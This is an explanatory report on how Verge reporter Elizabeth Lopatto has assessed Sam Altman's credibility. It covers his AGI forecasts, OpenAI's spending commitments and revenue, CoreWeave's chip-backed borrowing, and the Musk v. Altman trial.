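# Elizabeth Lopatto on Sam Altman's Public Claims and Credibility

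## Who Elizabeth Lopatto is and what she has written about Sam Altman

Elizabeth Lopatto is a senior reporter at The Verge, an American technology news site, where she writes about technology, money and human behavior. Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Since 2024 Lopatto has published a series of pieces that bear on whether to believe what Altman says. She relies mostly on evidence that outsiders can check: the performance of AI products, the financial reports of companies that do business with OpenAI, and the record of Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of betraying the organization's nonprofit mission.

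Before joining The Verge, Lopatto spent seven years at Bloomberg News covering drug makers, biotechnology and science, according to Talking Biz News, a site that follows business journalists. *Elizabeth Lopatto*, a short biography from the Computer History Museum, also lists work for Seed Magazine and credits her with founding the Kenyon Review's blog. She joined The Verge in 2014 as science editor and became deputy editor, in charge of science and transportation coverage. She oversaw investigations, including one into pricing scams for allergy treatments. She then returned to reporting, on money, the internet and the culture of business. On her author page in 2024, Lopatto described her beat as cryptocurrency, business, fintech and "Elon Musk for some reason," and said she had left editing because she "got tired of being an authority figure."

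She is a business reporter with a science background, not a specialist in machine learning. She tends to ask the questions about AI that a reporter might ask a biotechnology company with no approved drug: who is paying, what happens if the product is late, and who has already sold their shares.

### Altman and OpenAI

Altman was born in Chicago in 1985. He left Stanford University after two years and co-founded Loopt, a location-sharing service for phones, which Green Dot Corporation later bought for $43.4 million. He joined the startup accelerator Y Combinator in 2011 and has run OpenAI since 2019, according to Wikipedia's *Sam Altman*.

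OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial, Musk co-founded it and gave $38 million in the first years. By May 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Hayden Field, 2026) relays Altman's testimony about how OpenAI changed. In his account, Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, and in 2018 OpenAI raised a little under $50 million against a goal of $100 million. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control so that it could take money from investors who expected a return. In 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation, which may seek profit but must also weigh a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it.

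A federal court in Oakland heard Musk's case against Altman and OpenAI in April and May 2026. Musk's lawyers said that Altman and OpenAI had in effect stolen a charity. Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money, as Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He put the total raised so far at about $175 billion. Much of the questioning went back to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" and he returned within days. The judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI.

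OpenAI's stated purpose is to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for everyone's benefit. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Definitions vary, and Altman's own use of the word has shifted, so his forecasts of when it will arrive are hard to check. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Both depend on compute, the industry's word for the chips, data centers and electricity that companies need to train and run AI models. Most of the money goes to compute, which connects Altman's predictions about technology to his promises about spending.

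### The pieces that bear on Altman

Lopatto has written about Altman in long features, in trial reports and in the one-paragraph posts that The Verge runs between its articles.

- February 2024, feature. In *Artificial investment* (2024), which also circulated as *2024 is a year of reckoning for AI*, she compared investors' hopes for AI with company earnings and early experience of the products. Altman appears in one sentence, seeking trillions of dollars to remake the chip industry.
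- November 2025, podcast. She discussed the data center company CoreWeave on Decoder, The Verge's interview program, in The Verge's *The company at the heart of the AI bubble*.
- November 2025, feature. A week later came Lopatto's *I looked into CoreWeave and the abyss gazed back*, an investigation of CoreWeave's debts, customers and accounting. OpenAI is one of those customers.
- April 2026, short post. *Sam Altman is "unconstrained by truth"* pointed readers to the New Yorker profile, an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of whether Altman can be trusted.
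- May 2026, trial report. Lopatto, in *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman testifies in Musk v. Altman trial*, covered the evasive testimony of Altman's co-defendant.
- May 2026, live posts. She and Field followed Altman's own testimony from the courtroom, minute by minute.
- May 2026, trial report. Lopatto, in *Sam Altman's testimony in Musk lawsuit*, wrote up the same appearance at article length.
- May 2026, trial report. Lopatto (2026), in *What did we learn throughout Musk v. Altman?*, covered the closing arguments and listed the best gossip of the trial.

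Lopatto almost certainly wrote the February 2024 feature. Reposts of it carry no byline, but during a stock market sell-off that August she reminded readers, on her author page *Elizabeth Lopatto*, that she had warned them in February of "a year of reckoning." The April 2026 post, which appears under only the initial E, is probably also hers. It ends with a joke about whether OpenAI's leadership is intelligent, which sounds like her but is weak evidence of authorship.

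Altman is a minor figure in both long features. He becomes a main subject only in the coverage of the trial, where he testified and private messages had to be made public. None of the pieces is an interview with him. Her colleagues at The Verge have had more direct access. Alex Heath, for example, wrote about a dinner where Altman talked to a small group of reporters about the troubled launch of the GPT-5 model.

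Altman has set out his expectations for AGI and superintelligence in several essays, but a search found no full-length article by Lopatto about them. She gives his forecasts one sentence in the CoreWeave feature, where she sets them aside for the sake of argument without trying to refute them. The list above ends in May 2026, and she may well have written about him again since.

The remark that Altman "keeps saying AI is a bubble" while raising and spending enormous sums comes from The Verge's introduction to the Decoder episode, not from Lopatto's own findings. It explains why her editors sent her to report on the subject.

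### How she works

For much of her financial reporting, Lopatto reads companies' regulatory filings and redoes the arithmetic. One example is her analysis of the profit margin at CoreWeave, which rents out data centers full of Nvidia chips. In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave reported revenue of $1.4 billion and a "cost of revenue," the direct expense of providing the service, of $369 million. Those figures imply a margin of about 74 percent. Oracle expected 30 to 40 percent in a similar business, so Lopatto looked into why CoreWeave's margin was so much higher.

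She found it in depreciation, the loss in value of chips and buildings as they age. CoreWeave recorded most of it under a separate heading, "technology and infrastructure." She did not find that heading in the quarterly filings of Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle, and Meta counts the depreciation of its data centers as a cost of revenue. When she counted CoreWeave's $747 million of depreciation as a cost of revenue too, the margin fell to about 20 percent.

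She called that figure an estimate because CoreWeave had told her that the cost of revenue already included a small fraction of its depreciation. Her calculation counts that fraction twice, so the true margin is probably a little above 20 percent, still far below 74 percent. Her correction doesn't change the company's operating profit, which is calculated after all depreciation, so she exposed a flattering presentation of the business rather than a hidden loss.

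This technique works less well on OpenAI itself, which was a private company when she wrote the two features and published no such reports. She could see its finances only through press accounts and the filings of listed companies, such as CoreWeave, that had signed contracts with it.

Lopatto also questions the companies she writes about and reports how they respond. Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta all rent from CoreWeave while building their own data centers, and she asked how CoreWeave would compete if these customers became rivals. The company replied that it had long relationships with them and that the construction boom was "not a zero sum game." She printed the full reply, told readers that it "does not answer my question," and inferred that CoreWeave had no good answer. That inference is weaker than her observation that the company didn't answer, because a company may dodge a question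 to keep its plans from competitors, and press officers dodge out of habit. But readers who doubt her interpretation can judge the reply for themselves. She also reported that she had sent Nvidia four emails and received no response.

Lopatto relies on outside experts for technical and market judgments, and her CoreWeave feature gives skeptics more space than optimists. She most often quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, who thought the company was borrowing to pay the interest on earlier loans. Researchers at the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, two organizations known for criticizing the AI industry, raise other doubts. The case for CoreWeave comes mainly from its spokeswoman and from Brendan Burke, an industry analyst who thought its engineering might justify its high prices.

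At the trial, Lopatto compared what people said in the courtroom with emails, text messages and term sheets, which are short summaries of a proposed deal. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, questioned Altman about terms in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft that did not appear in a 2018 term sheet. The questioning sounded damaging, but Lopatto pointed out that the parties had not negotiated those terms until after 2020, so they could not have been in the earlier document. Reporters write live posts before the other side has had its turn. Lopatto had seen more of the evidence when she wrote her later articles, so those deserve more weight where the two differ.

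Lopatto writes in the first person, swears, and makes fun of nearly everyone, including herself. During Altman's testimony she proposed a drinking game in which readers would drink whenever someone said "I don't recall." Some of her jokes qualify her claims. She reported that Altman looked bewildered to be in court at all, then added that "maybe that's just how his eyebrows look at all times," which is a fair warning that people can learn only so much from a witness's face. Other jokes take the place of an argument, and readers have to separate what she found out from what she thinks of the people involved. She makes this easier than many reporters do, because she rarely disguises an opinion as a neutral statement.

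### What "credibility" can mean

People who ask whether Altman is credible may be asking about his forecasts, his finances or his honesty, and evidence about one may be useless for judging another.

A forecast is credible if there are good reasons to expect it to come true. Lopatto attributes to Altman the view that AI will surpass human intelligence in 2030 and upend everyone's job. He may believe this completely and still be wrong, so the forecast's credibility depends instead on how capable AI systems are, how fast they are improving, and whether the forecast is precise enough to be proven wrong.

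A spending plan is credible if someone can pay for it. The relevant evidence is revenue, contracts, loan terms and cash burn, which is the amount by which a company's cash spending exceeds its cash income over a period. A chief executive can describe such a plan honestly and still be unable to afford it. The plan also depends on the forecast, because lenders and investors are putting up money in the expectation that demand for AI will grow very quickly. If the technology arrives ten years late, the loans will come due long before it does, though a historian may still consider the prediction roughly right.

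Whether Altman tells the truth about events he took part in is a separate question, which emails, contracts and other witnesses can often settle. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was referring to this kind of truthfulness when she said that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe," according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). Jurors could compare Altman's account of OpenAI's early years with the messages he sent at the time, but they had no such record for checking when AGI will arrive or whether OpenAI will be able to pay for the data centers it has ordered.

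## Altman's forecasts of AGI and superintelligence against what AI products could do

Altman has made many of his forecasts in short essays. In "The Intelligence Age," from September 2024, he wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days." Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, took this to mean sooner than many people expect. Two thousand days would end in early 2030 and four thousand in 2035, and Altman added that it might take longer, so nobody can say yet that the forecast was wrong.

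In January 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it." According to TIME, OpenAI traditionally defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." Altman also thought that the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. Two weeks later, as rumors spread that OpenAI already had AGI, he wrote that it had not built it and told fans to cut their expectations by "100x" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*).

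Altman made his most specific forecasts in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He wrote that "the takeoff has started," partly meaning that AI was already helping researchers build better AI, though not yet rewriting its own code unaided. Fortune (2025) reported that people argued hotly about this on social media and that new research might support him. Altman also wrote that agents that do "real cognitive work" had arrived in 2025, that systems that "can figure out novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (December 2025), he called it "almost certain" that OpenAI would build superintelligence within another ten years.

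Altman's statements about AGI have changed much more. In December 2024 he guessed that it would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less," which Quartz called backtracking because he had earlier hinted that AGI would come in 2025. When CNBC asked him about GPT-5 in August 2025, he said AGI was "not a super useful term," according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI...* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that month that "AGI fever" was subsiding across the industry. Altman still used the term, however, to say that GPT-5 fell short of AGI because it couldn't learn continually, as Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* reported.

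Windows Central has also reported Altman's suggestion that AGI may already be here. That is hard to reconcile with an entry, apparently from 2026, in Glenn Lockwood's log of forecasts, in which Altman says OpenAI is "not quite yet" at AGI but will have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity," the point at which AI surpasses people. The analyst Brian Jackson disagreed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), saying that AI was not yet setting its own goals or sustaining itself.

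Outsiders can check whether an AI system has found something new in 2026, but not whether OpenAI has an internal system that Altman would call AGI, because they can't access the system and he chooses the definition.

### Lopatto's year of reckoning

In *Artificial investment*, her main article on what AI products could do, Lopatto asked whether businesses were getting enough out of AI to justify what investors expected of it. The article came out seven months before "The Intelligence Age," so it isn't a reply to any of these forecasts.

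She started with the latest earnings. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that quarterly revenue had risen more than 13 percent, to $86.2 billion, but its shares fell more than 7 percent the next day. Microsoft's net income had risen 33 percent, and its shares fell 2 percent. "Investors weren't expecting good," she wrote. "They were expecting perfect." She thought AI might be following the Gartner hype cycle, a consulting firm's model in which a new technology passes from a "peak of inflated expectations" into a "trough of disillusionment."

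The share prices are weak evidence about chatbots. Fortune (2024) attributed Alphabet's fall largely to disappointing advertising revenue and noted that both companies' shares had recovered much of the loss by the next morning. Investors did seem uneasy about the cost of AI infrastructure, so the worry Lopatto described had some basis.

Her evidence about the products is better. She treated Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers and office workers, as an indicator for the whole field because Microsoft was ahead of its rivals and close observers expected software development to be among the first areas to adopt AI. Copilot's uptake had been slower than expected. Microsoft had dropped its 300-subscription minimum for companies, and use seemed to fall off a month after an initial surge. Adding AI to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had barely changed its market share.

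Lopatto also ran a small test. She had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini summarize podcasts she didn't especially want to hear, then listened to the podcasts. The summaries were "technically correct" but missed insinuation, "subtle digs against rivals" and anything that required background knowledge. Asking for the summaries and reading them only added time to the job. Her evidence is anecdotal, since she gave no count of podcasts or errors, but it illustrates her broader point that a tool may save no time if a person has to check its work.

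Lopatto announced a year of reckoning at the top of the article, but by the end she had softened this to a conditional forecast, which was sensible but very hard to get wrong. If businesses found uses that saved money, AI might be on a path to sustainability; if they got bad publicity and lawsuits with little gain in productivity, the trough might be very deep.

Two months later, evidence on her chosen indicator contradicted her view. Fortune (2024) reported in April that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said workplaces were adopting Copilot faster than any suite the company had sold before, and that AI accounted for 7 percentage points of the 31 percent growth in Microsoft's cloud business. Nadella was promoting his own product, and companies can adopt a tool without getting much from it, but sales were not stalling.

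In her August 2024 post reminding readers of her warning, Lopatto attributed the stock market sell-off "at least in part" to Wall Street losing confidence in AI. She also pointed to three surprising pieces of economic data. Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, thought generative AI's comedown would be painful but "not a bad thing."

In another post from around that time, Lopatto passed on a letter to investors from the investment firm Elliott Management. Elliott thought that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was in a bubble, and that many supposed uses of AI were "never going to be cost-efficient, are never going to actually work right." Lopatto called the firm's people "terror machines" and reported their argument without endorsing it. Their claim was also much stronger than her own in February, when she doubted that the tools were worth their price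 yet.

On February 5, 2025, a reader who had saved the feature under its other title, *2024 is a year of reckoning for AI*, noted that it didn't feel as though the reckoning had come "(yet)." The reader added that the companies were burning more money than ever and that AGI "continues to be around the corner."

Other writers have since announced reckonings. Will Heaven of MIT Technology Review called 2025 a year of reckoning, in an article that Low (2025) reposted, because business adoption was stalling and many projects never got past the pilot stage. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) described another, after companies found that AI could be extraordinary in targeted uses but ruinously expensive when they used it for everything. Since writers can place a reckoning in 2024, 2025 or 2026, a forecast of one is about as hard to check as a forecast of AGI. The reckoning in Axios also differs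 from the one Lopatto had in mind, because those companies overspent on tools that worked.

### "Vaporware until it ships"

Lopatto stated her view of forecasts most clearly in her November 2025 investigation of CoreWeave. A company spokeswoman had told her that CoreWeave and its partners were "defining the next-generation operating system for civilization." Lopatto answered that AI "so far can't so much as turn on the lights," and reminded readers that "when it comes to future claims, everything is vaporware until it ships." Vaporware is a product that a company has announced but not delivered, and may never deliver.

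She was answering CoreWeave, but the rule also fits Altman's forecasts. By that rule, "a few thousand days" gives a customer or a lender nothing to rely on. The rule doesn't show that the forecast is false, or help decide which of two undelivered technologies is more likely to arrive. Customers can wait for the product, but a government writing safety rules or a student choosing a career has to act before it exists and needs some estimate of what is coming.

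### What has happened since

AI has since improved far more than readers of *Artificial investment* had reason to expect. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon," the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

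Altman wrote that systems capable of "novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026. Mathematics is a good test of this forecast, which proved correct. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

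OpenAI had not released the model, so it was still vaporware under a strict reading of Lopatto's rule. But the proofs were public, and mathematicians could check them without using the model. The rule works better if it requires results that outsiders can check, whether or not anyone can buy the product.

Altman's hope that agents would change companies' output in 2025 looks a little early. Agents did arrive, and Axios says they made the early skepticism look outdated, but in December 2025 Heaven still described pilot projects that had stalled.

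AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic in the 18 months of predictions that the writer Benjamin Todd scored for *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). AI experts underestimated progress, and the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) underestimated it the most. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. Todd's finding covers company leaders as a group, not Altman individually, but it is a reason to discount his forecasts slightly rather than ignore them.

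Several of Lopatto's doubts no longer hold. In February 2024 she wrote that ChatGPT's growth had "ground to a halt"; the following January Altman reported that weekly users had grown from about 100 million to more than 300 million. One of her sources, Brendan Burke, had told her that developers were still testing whether Copilot helped or distracted them. There is now little doubt that models help, since they can finish software tasks of a day or more. Her joke about the lights is also dated. The podcast test is out of date too, though METR's tasks and OpenAI's proofs don't refute it, since neither measures whether a model notices a dig at a rival.

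Her point about human review holds up better. A model still fails half the time on tasks at the limit of its time horizon, and METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. Much office work has no answer key, so a person has to review the result. Her doubts about cost also remain. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Alphabet's cash flow had turned negative. Brad Warden, a portfolio manager, called the big spenders "guilty until proven innocent," even though he expected them to see returns.

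This progress doesn't affect Lopatto's objection to treating a forecast as a product. Altman's forecast about novel insights came true in 2026, but anyone who paid for it in 2025 as if it were a finished product was taking a risk.

### The wider argument over AI skepticism

Casey Newton made the general case against AI skepticism in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024. He mainly criticized Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, and didn't mention Lopatto. Newton complained that people who think AI "is fake and sucks" are "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while researchers keep raising the ceiling. Marcus had made fun of GPT-2's arithmetic and GPT-3's reasoning, and then GPT-4 got his test questions right. Marcus replied that newer models often train on the exact examples that critics publish, and that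 rapid growth usually stops, as it does in babies.

The two years since have supported Newton's view of AI's capabilities. His complaint applies to Lopatto's podcast test, which measured what chatbots could do in early 2024, not how fast they were improving. But she never argued that AI was fake. She reported little doubt that businesses wanted it, and asked whether it was worth the price. Newton took the industry's plan to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on infrastructure as a signal that companies had "already seen something real." But Lopatto was asking whether spending of that kind made sense, so the plan to spend can't settle her question.

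Ed Zitron, another skeptic, replied to Newton similarly but less politely. In Where's Your Ed At's *Reality Check*, he called Newton a "nakedly-captured booster" and complained that nobody had convincingly explained how OpenAI would stop losing money, a question that a better score on a mathematics benchmark doesn't resolve.

David Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, argued in *It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word* (The Atlantic, October 2024) that Altman's talk of a spectacular future distracts people from the shortcomings of present products, and that people should judge AI by what it does now. His advice is close to Lopatto's rule, though he wasn't writing about her. A year later, Quartz wrote that Altman was "locked into promising the world" because he had a huge valuation to justify.

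A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that a forecast is wrong. Readers who took Karpf's advice in October 2024 would have judged that month's chatbots fairly accurately but had little warning of what models could do two years later. His suspicion is more useful for claims that nobody outside OpenAI can test, such as Altman's claim about an internal system he would call AGI.

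## Altman's spending plans against OpenAI's accounts

By November 2025, OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing infrastructure over roughly eight years. Its reported revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion. Spread evenly, the commitments come to $175 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow more than 13-fold to cover an average year's computing bill. The bills won't arrive evenly, since OpenAI pays for much of the capacity only as data centers open. Its revenue was also growing fast, though these figures don't show whether it will grow enough.

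Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital owns OpenAI shares, asked Altman about the gap on his podcast, BG2. Altman replied, "We're doing well more revenue than that," and told Gerstner that if he wanted to sell his shares, "I'll find you a buyer." He predicted that revenue would grow steeply. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman sometimes wishes OpenAI were public* (2025) that Altman also wished people who wrote that OpenAI was about to go out of business could short its stock (bet that the price would fall), so that he could "see them get burned."

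Altman was right that there were buyers for OpenAI's shares. Investors had valued the company at $500 billion in October 2025. *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO* (Olson, 2026) reports that by April 2026 it had closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. That valuation includes the new money, so investors priced the existing company at $730 billion, 46 percent more than in October. But anyone who bought Gerstner's shares would have paid Gerstner, not OpenAI, so Altman's offer answered Gerstner's question only indirectly, as a sign that OpenAI could sell new shares too.

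Altman's claim about revenue is harder to defend. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion. Altman may have meant the annualized pace of sales that autumn, which in a growing company exceeds the total for the year. Still, the year's revenue was about the figure Gerstner had quoted.

Altman's remarks that AI is a bubble puzzled Nilay Patel, host of The Verge's Decoder podcast. The remarks are compatible with Altman's fundraising, because a chief executive who expects investors to lose enthusiasm has good reason to raise money first. But they weaken his reply to Gerstner, because eager buyers in a bubble are poor evidence that a company is worth its price.

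### How CoreWeave borrows against OpenAI's promise

Lopatto used the filings of CoreWeave, an OpenAI supplier, to examine OpenAI from the supplier's side. CoreWeave went public in March 2025 and had no other business to complicate its accounts. It had mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum before turning to AI in 2022. In August 2023, Lopatto reported that it was borrowing against Nvidia chips to buy more of them. The Verge's *Using Nvidia GPUs as collateral is spreading* (2023) compared this arrangement to a snake eating its own tail.

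In her November 2025 investigation, Lopatto described how such borrowing supports CoreWeave's business with OpenAI:

1. OpenAI signs a contract to rent computing power. The first, in March 2025, was worth $11.9 billion over five years, and expansions in May and September raised the total to $22.4 billion.
2. CoreWeave sets up a special purpose vehicle, a subsidiary with its own assets and debts. The subsidiary holds the chips and other equipment for the contract, which can protect them if another part of the company goes bankrupt.
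3. The subsidiary takes out a delayed draw term loan, which pays out in stages as the borrower meets the lenders' conditions. The equipment and the OpenAI contract are the collateral, the property that lenders can seize if the borrower doesn't repay.
4. CoreWeave installs the chips and rents them to OpenAI.
5. OpenAI pays its bills, and CoreWeave uses the money to repay the lenders with interest.

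CoreWeave announced a $2.6 billion loan of this kind in July 2025, at an interest rate of about 9 percent. OpenAI, the customer, had no credit rating. The loan would probably have been cheaper if the customer had an investment-grade rating, which means that credit agencies consider it likely to repay its debts.

Under that loan, CoreWeave must bill or receive at least 85 percent of the revenue it projected for the current month and the two before it. If it projected $100 million a month, it would need $255 million over the three months. Losing one full month of revenue would therefore put the loan in default, which lets lenders demand all their money back at once. Lopatto concluded that a missed payment by OpenAI could cause a default. But CoreWeave might be able to meet the "bill or receive" condition by sending OpenAI an invoice, even if OpenAI pays it late. A canceled contract or an unfinished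 data center looks more dangerous, because CoreWeave would have nothing to bill.

OpenAI can cancel some or all of its contract if CoreWeave repeatedly delivers late. The analyst Gil Luria told Lopatto that CoreWeave would go bankrupt if that happened. The contract may also end after five years, since OpenAI expects its own data center project, Stargate, to supply 75 percent of its computing power by 2030.

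CoreWeave had already been in technical default on another loan, meaning it broke some of the terms but still paid on time. Blackstone, the lender, waived the violation without asking for a penalty. A default does not always ruin the borrower, though a lender would probably be less forgiving if the customer whose payments support the loan had stopped paying.

Lopatto worried most about CoreWeave's interest payments. In the third quarter of 2025, the company's operating income (profit before interest and taxes) was $51.9 million, and its interest expense was $310 million. It earned about 17 cents for every dollar of interest it owed, which fits Luria's view that it was borrowing to pay interest on earlier loans.

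That comparison is somewhat harsh, because depreciation reduces operating income but uses no cash in the quarter when a company records it. Adding CoreWeave's $747 million of depreciation back to its operating income gives about $800 million, more than enough to pay the interest. CoreWeave was borrowing mainly to build. But it will eventually have to replace its chips, so Luria's warning becomes more accurate the faster they wear out or go out of date.

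### CoreWeave's replies

Nvidia sold chips to CoreWeave, owned about $4 billion of its shares and rented computing power from it. Critics call such deals circular because a supplier provides money that its customer then spends on the supplier's products. Lia Davis, CoreWeave's head of communications, wrote that the investments "are not circular; they are complementary," and described an ecosystem "all rowing in the same direction."

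Lopatto first answered with her rule about vaporware. Later in the article she gave a more useful answer, a simplified example in which Nvidia invests one dollar in a company that borrows from others and promptly buys five dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Davis has a point, because most of the money in the example comes from outside lenders, so Nvidia isn't just getting its own money back. But those lenders will bear much of the loss if the customers stop paying, while Nvidia will already have made its sale.

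Davis also said that special purpose vehicles lowered borrowing costs, that customers were not paying late, and that CoreWeave had matched every contract in its backlog to a specific data center. May Hen, a fiscal sociologist at the University of Cambridge, told Lopatto that the vehicles looked "pretty standard." Lopatto compared the arrangement to Enron, the energy company that used special purpose vehicles to hide its debts, but she and Luria both said the main difference was that Enron lied, while CoreWeave and Nvidia were doing everything openly.

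### What the podcast and "Chipwrecked" add

On Decoder, Lopatto connected Nvidia's support for CoreWeave to doubts about OpenAI. She said a bank might worry that OpenAI, which was losing money, "may not be able to pay its bills." In September 2025 Nvidia had signed a $6.3 billion contract with CoreWeave, which many people read as a promise to rent capacity that other customers didn't want. Lopatto said the contract gave lenders reason to believe that somebody would pay. She was more careful in the article, where she noted that Nvidia would not necessarily take all of the unused capacity.

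She also described $350 million of CoreWeave stock as something CoreWeave had given OpenAI, whereas she wrote in her article that OpenAI invested $350 million. Free stock would in effect have been a discount on the computing power, while an investment would mean that OpenAI was helping to finance its supplier while losing money itself.

Patel suggested that companies have always helped to create their own customers. Lopatto agreed that Nvidia would probably make that argument, and said of her doubts about CoreWeave, "I could be wrong." But she dismissed as "delusional" a claim by its chief executive, Michael Intrator, that the spending was not a lot of money if the economy doubles in size. She compared AI adoption to online shopping, which took about 25 years to reach a quarter of retail sales. Pets.com failed in 2000 with much the same idea that later made Chewy a success. If businesses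 adopt AI that slowly, CoreWeave's lenders are unlikely to wait that long.

A month later, Lopatto asked in *Chipwrecked* who would rescue these companies. She found that chip-backed loans ranged from 50 to 110 percent of the value of their collateral. At 110 percent, the chips are worth less than the loan from the first day. Most of the collateral is Nvidia chips, which gives Nvidia a strong incentive to keep borrowers in business. If several failed at once, lenders would sell their used chips and undercut the market for new ones. Lopatto thought Nvidia would bail companies out for as long as it could, and that growing competition from Google and others might limit how long it could do so.

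OpenAI is a smaller part of this article. CoreWeave's data center, delayed partly by rain in Texas, turned out to be for OpenAI, so the cancellation clause was a practical concern. Lopatto also wrote that OpenAI "is connected to virtually everything in the field" and would do serious damage if it failed. She acknowledged that she was speculating and quoted the economist Peter Berezin, who doubted that AI debt at its current level could directly cause a financial crisis.

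Other writers have independently reached similar conclusions. Simon White, a Bloomberg strategist, compared chip-backed debt to the mortgage securities of about 2006, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Wall Street Is Doing to GPUs What It Did to Mortgages* (2026). Ed Zitron went further in Where's Your Ed At's *CoreWeave Is A Time Bomb*, writing that it was unclear how the company would last another six months, but it did. Lopatto mentioned an "inevitable collapse" in passing but gave no date, which makes her prediction safer and less informative.

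The best evidence against her worry is that some chip-backed loans have become much cheaper. They cost about 14 percent in 2023, but by 2026 some had investment-grade ratings and cost only 2.25 percentage points more than a benchmark rate, according to *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026) by Wing VC, a venture capital firm with an interest in the boom. It also reports that CoreWeave pays 4.5 to 5.5 points over the benchmark when a weaker customer is behind the loan, even though the hardware is much the same. Lenders are judging the customer more than the chips, which was Lopatto's reason for asking whether OpenAI could pay.

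### CoreWeave a year later

CoreWeave's results for the third quarter of 2026 support both sides. The newer figures are from Dina (2026), *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*.

| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.4 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Operating income | $51.9 million | $207 million |
| Interest expense | $310 million | $846 million |
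| Operating income per dollar of interest | 17 cents | 24 cents |
| Net loss | $110 million | $709 million |
| Debt at end of quarter | $14 billion | $46.9 billion |

CoreWeave clearly still has demand. Its backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts, reached $132.5 billion, and it expected customers to pay about $9 billion in advance over the following three months. Operating income also covers a slightly larger share of the interest than it did. But debt has grown faster than revenue, and the gap between operating income and interest has widened from $258 million to $639 million. The backlog will also become revenue only if customers honor their contracts.

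CoreWeave's shares and bonds fell sharply in October 2026. Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) described this as one of the deepest crises of confidence yet in the AI construction boom. The next month, CoreWeave said that at current rates it would sell no more unsecured debt (debt without collateral) at the parent company through 2027. It planned instead to borrow against customer contracts, at about half the interest rate on its junk bonds, which are rated below investment grade. This ties CoreWeave's borrowing more closely to its customers' ability to pay.

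### OpenAI's accounts in 2026

OpenAI's revenue has grown steeply, as Altman told Gerstner it would. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, it rose 18 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion, which implies about $5.7 billion in the first, and reached $10 billion in the third. Third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier, which is far faster growth than Lopatto's comparison with online shopping would suggest.

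OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some costs, also grew, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. Including stock-based pay, the third-quarter loss was about $13.5 billion. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash over the year, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

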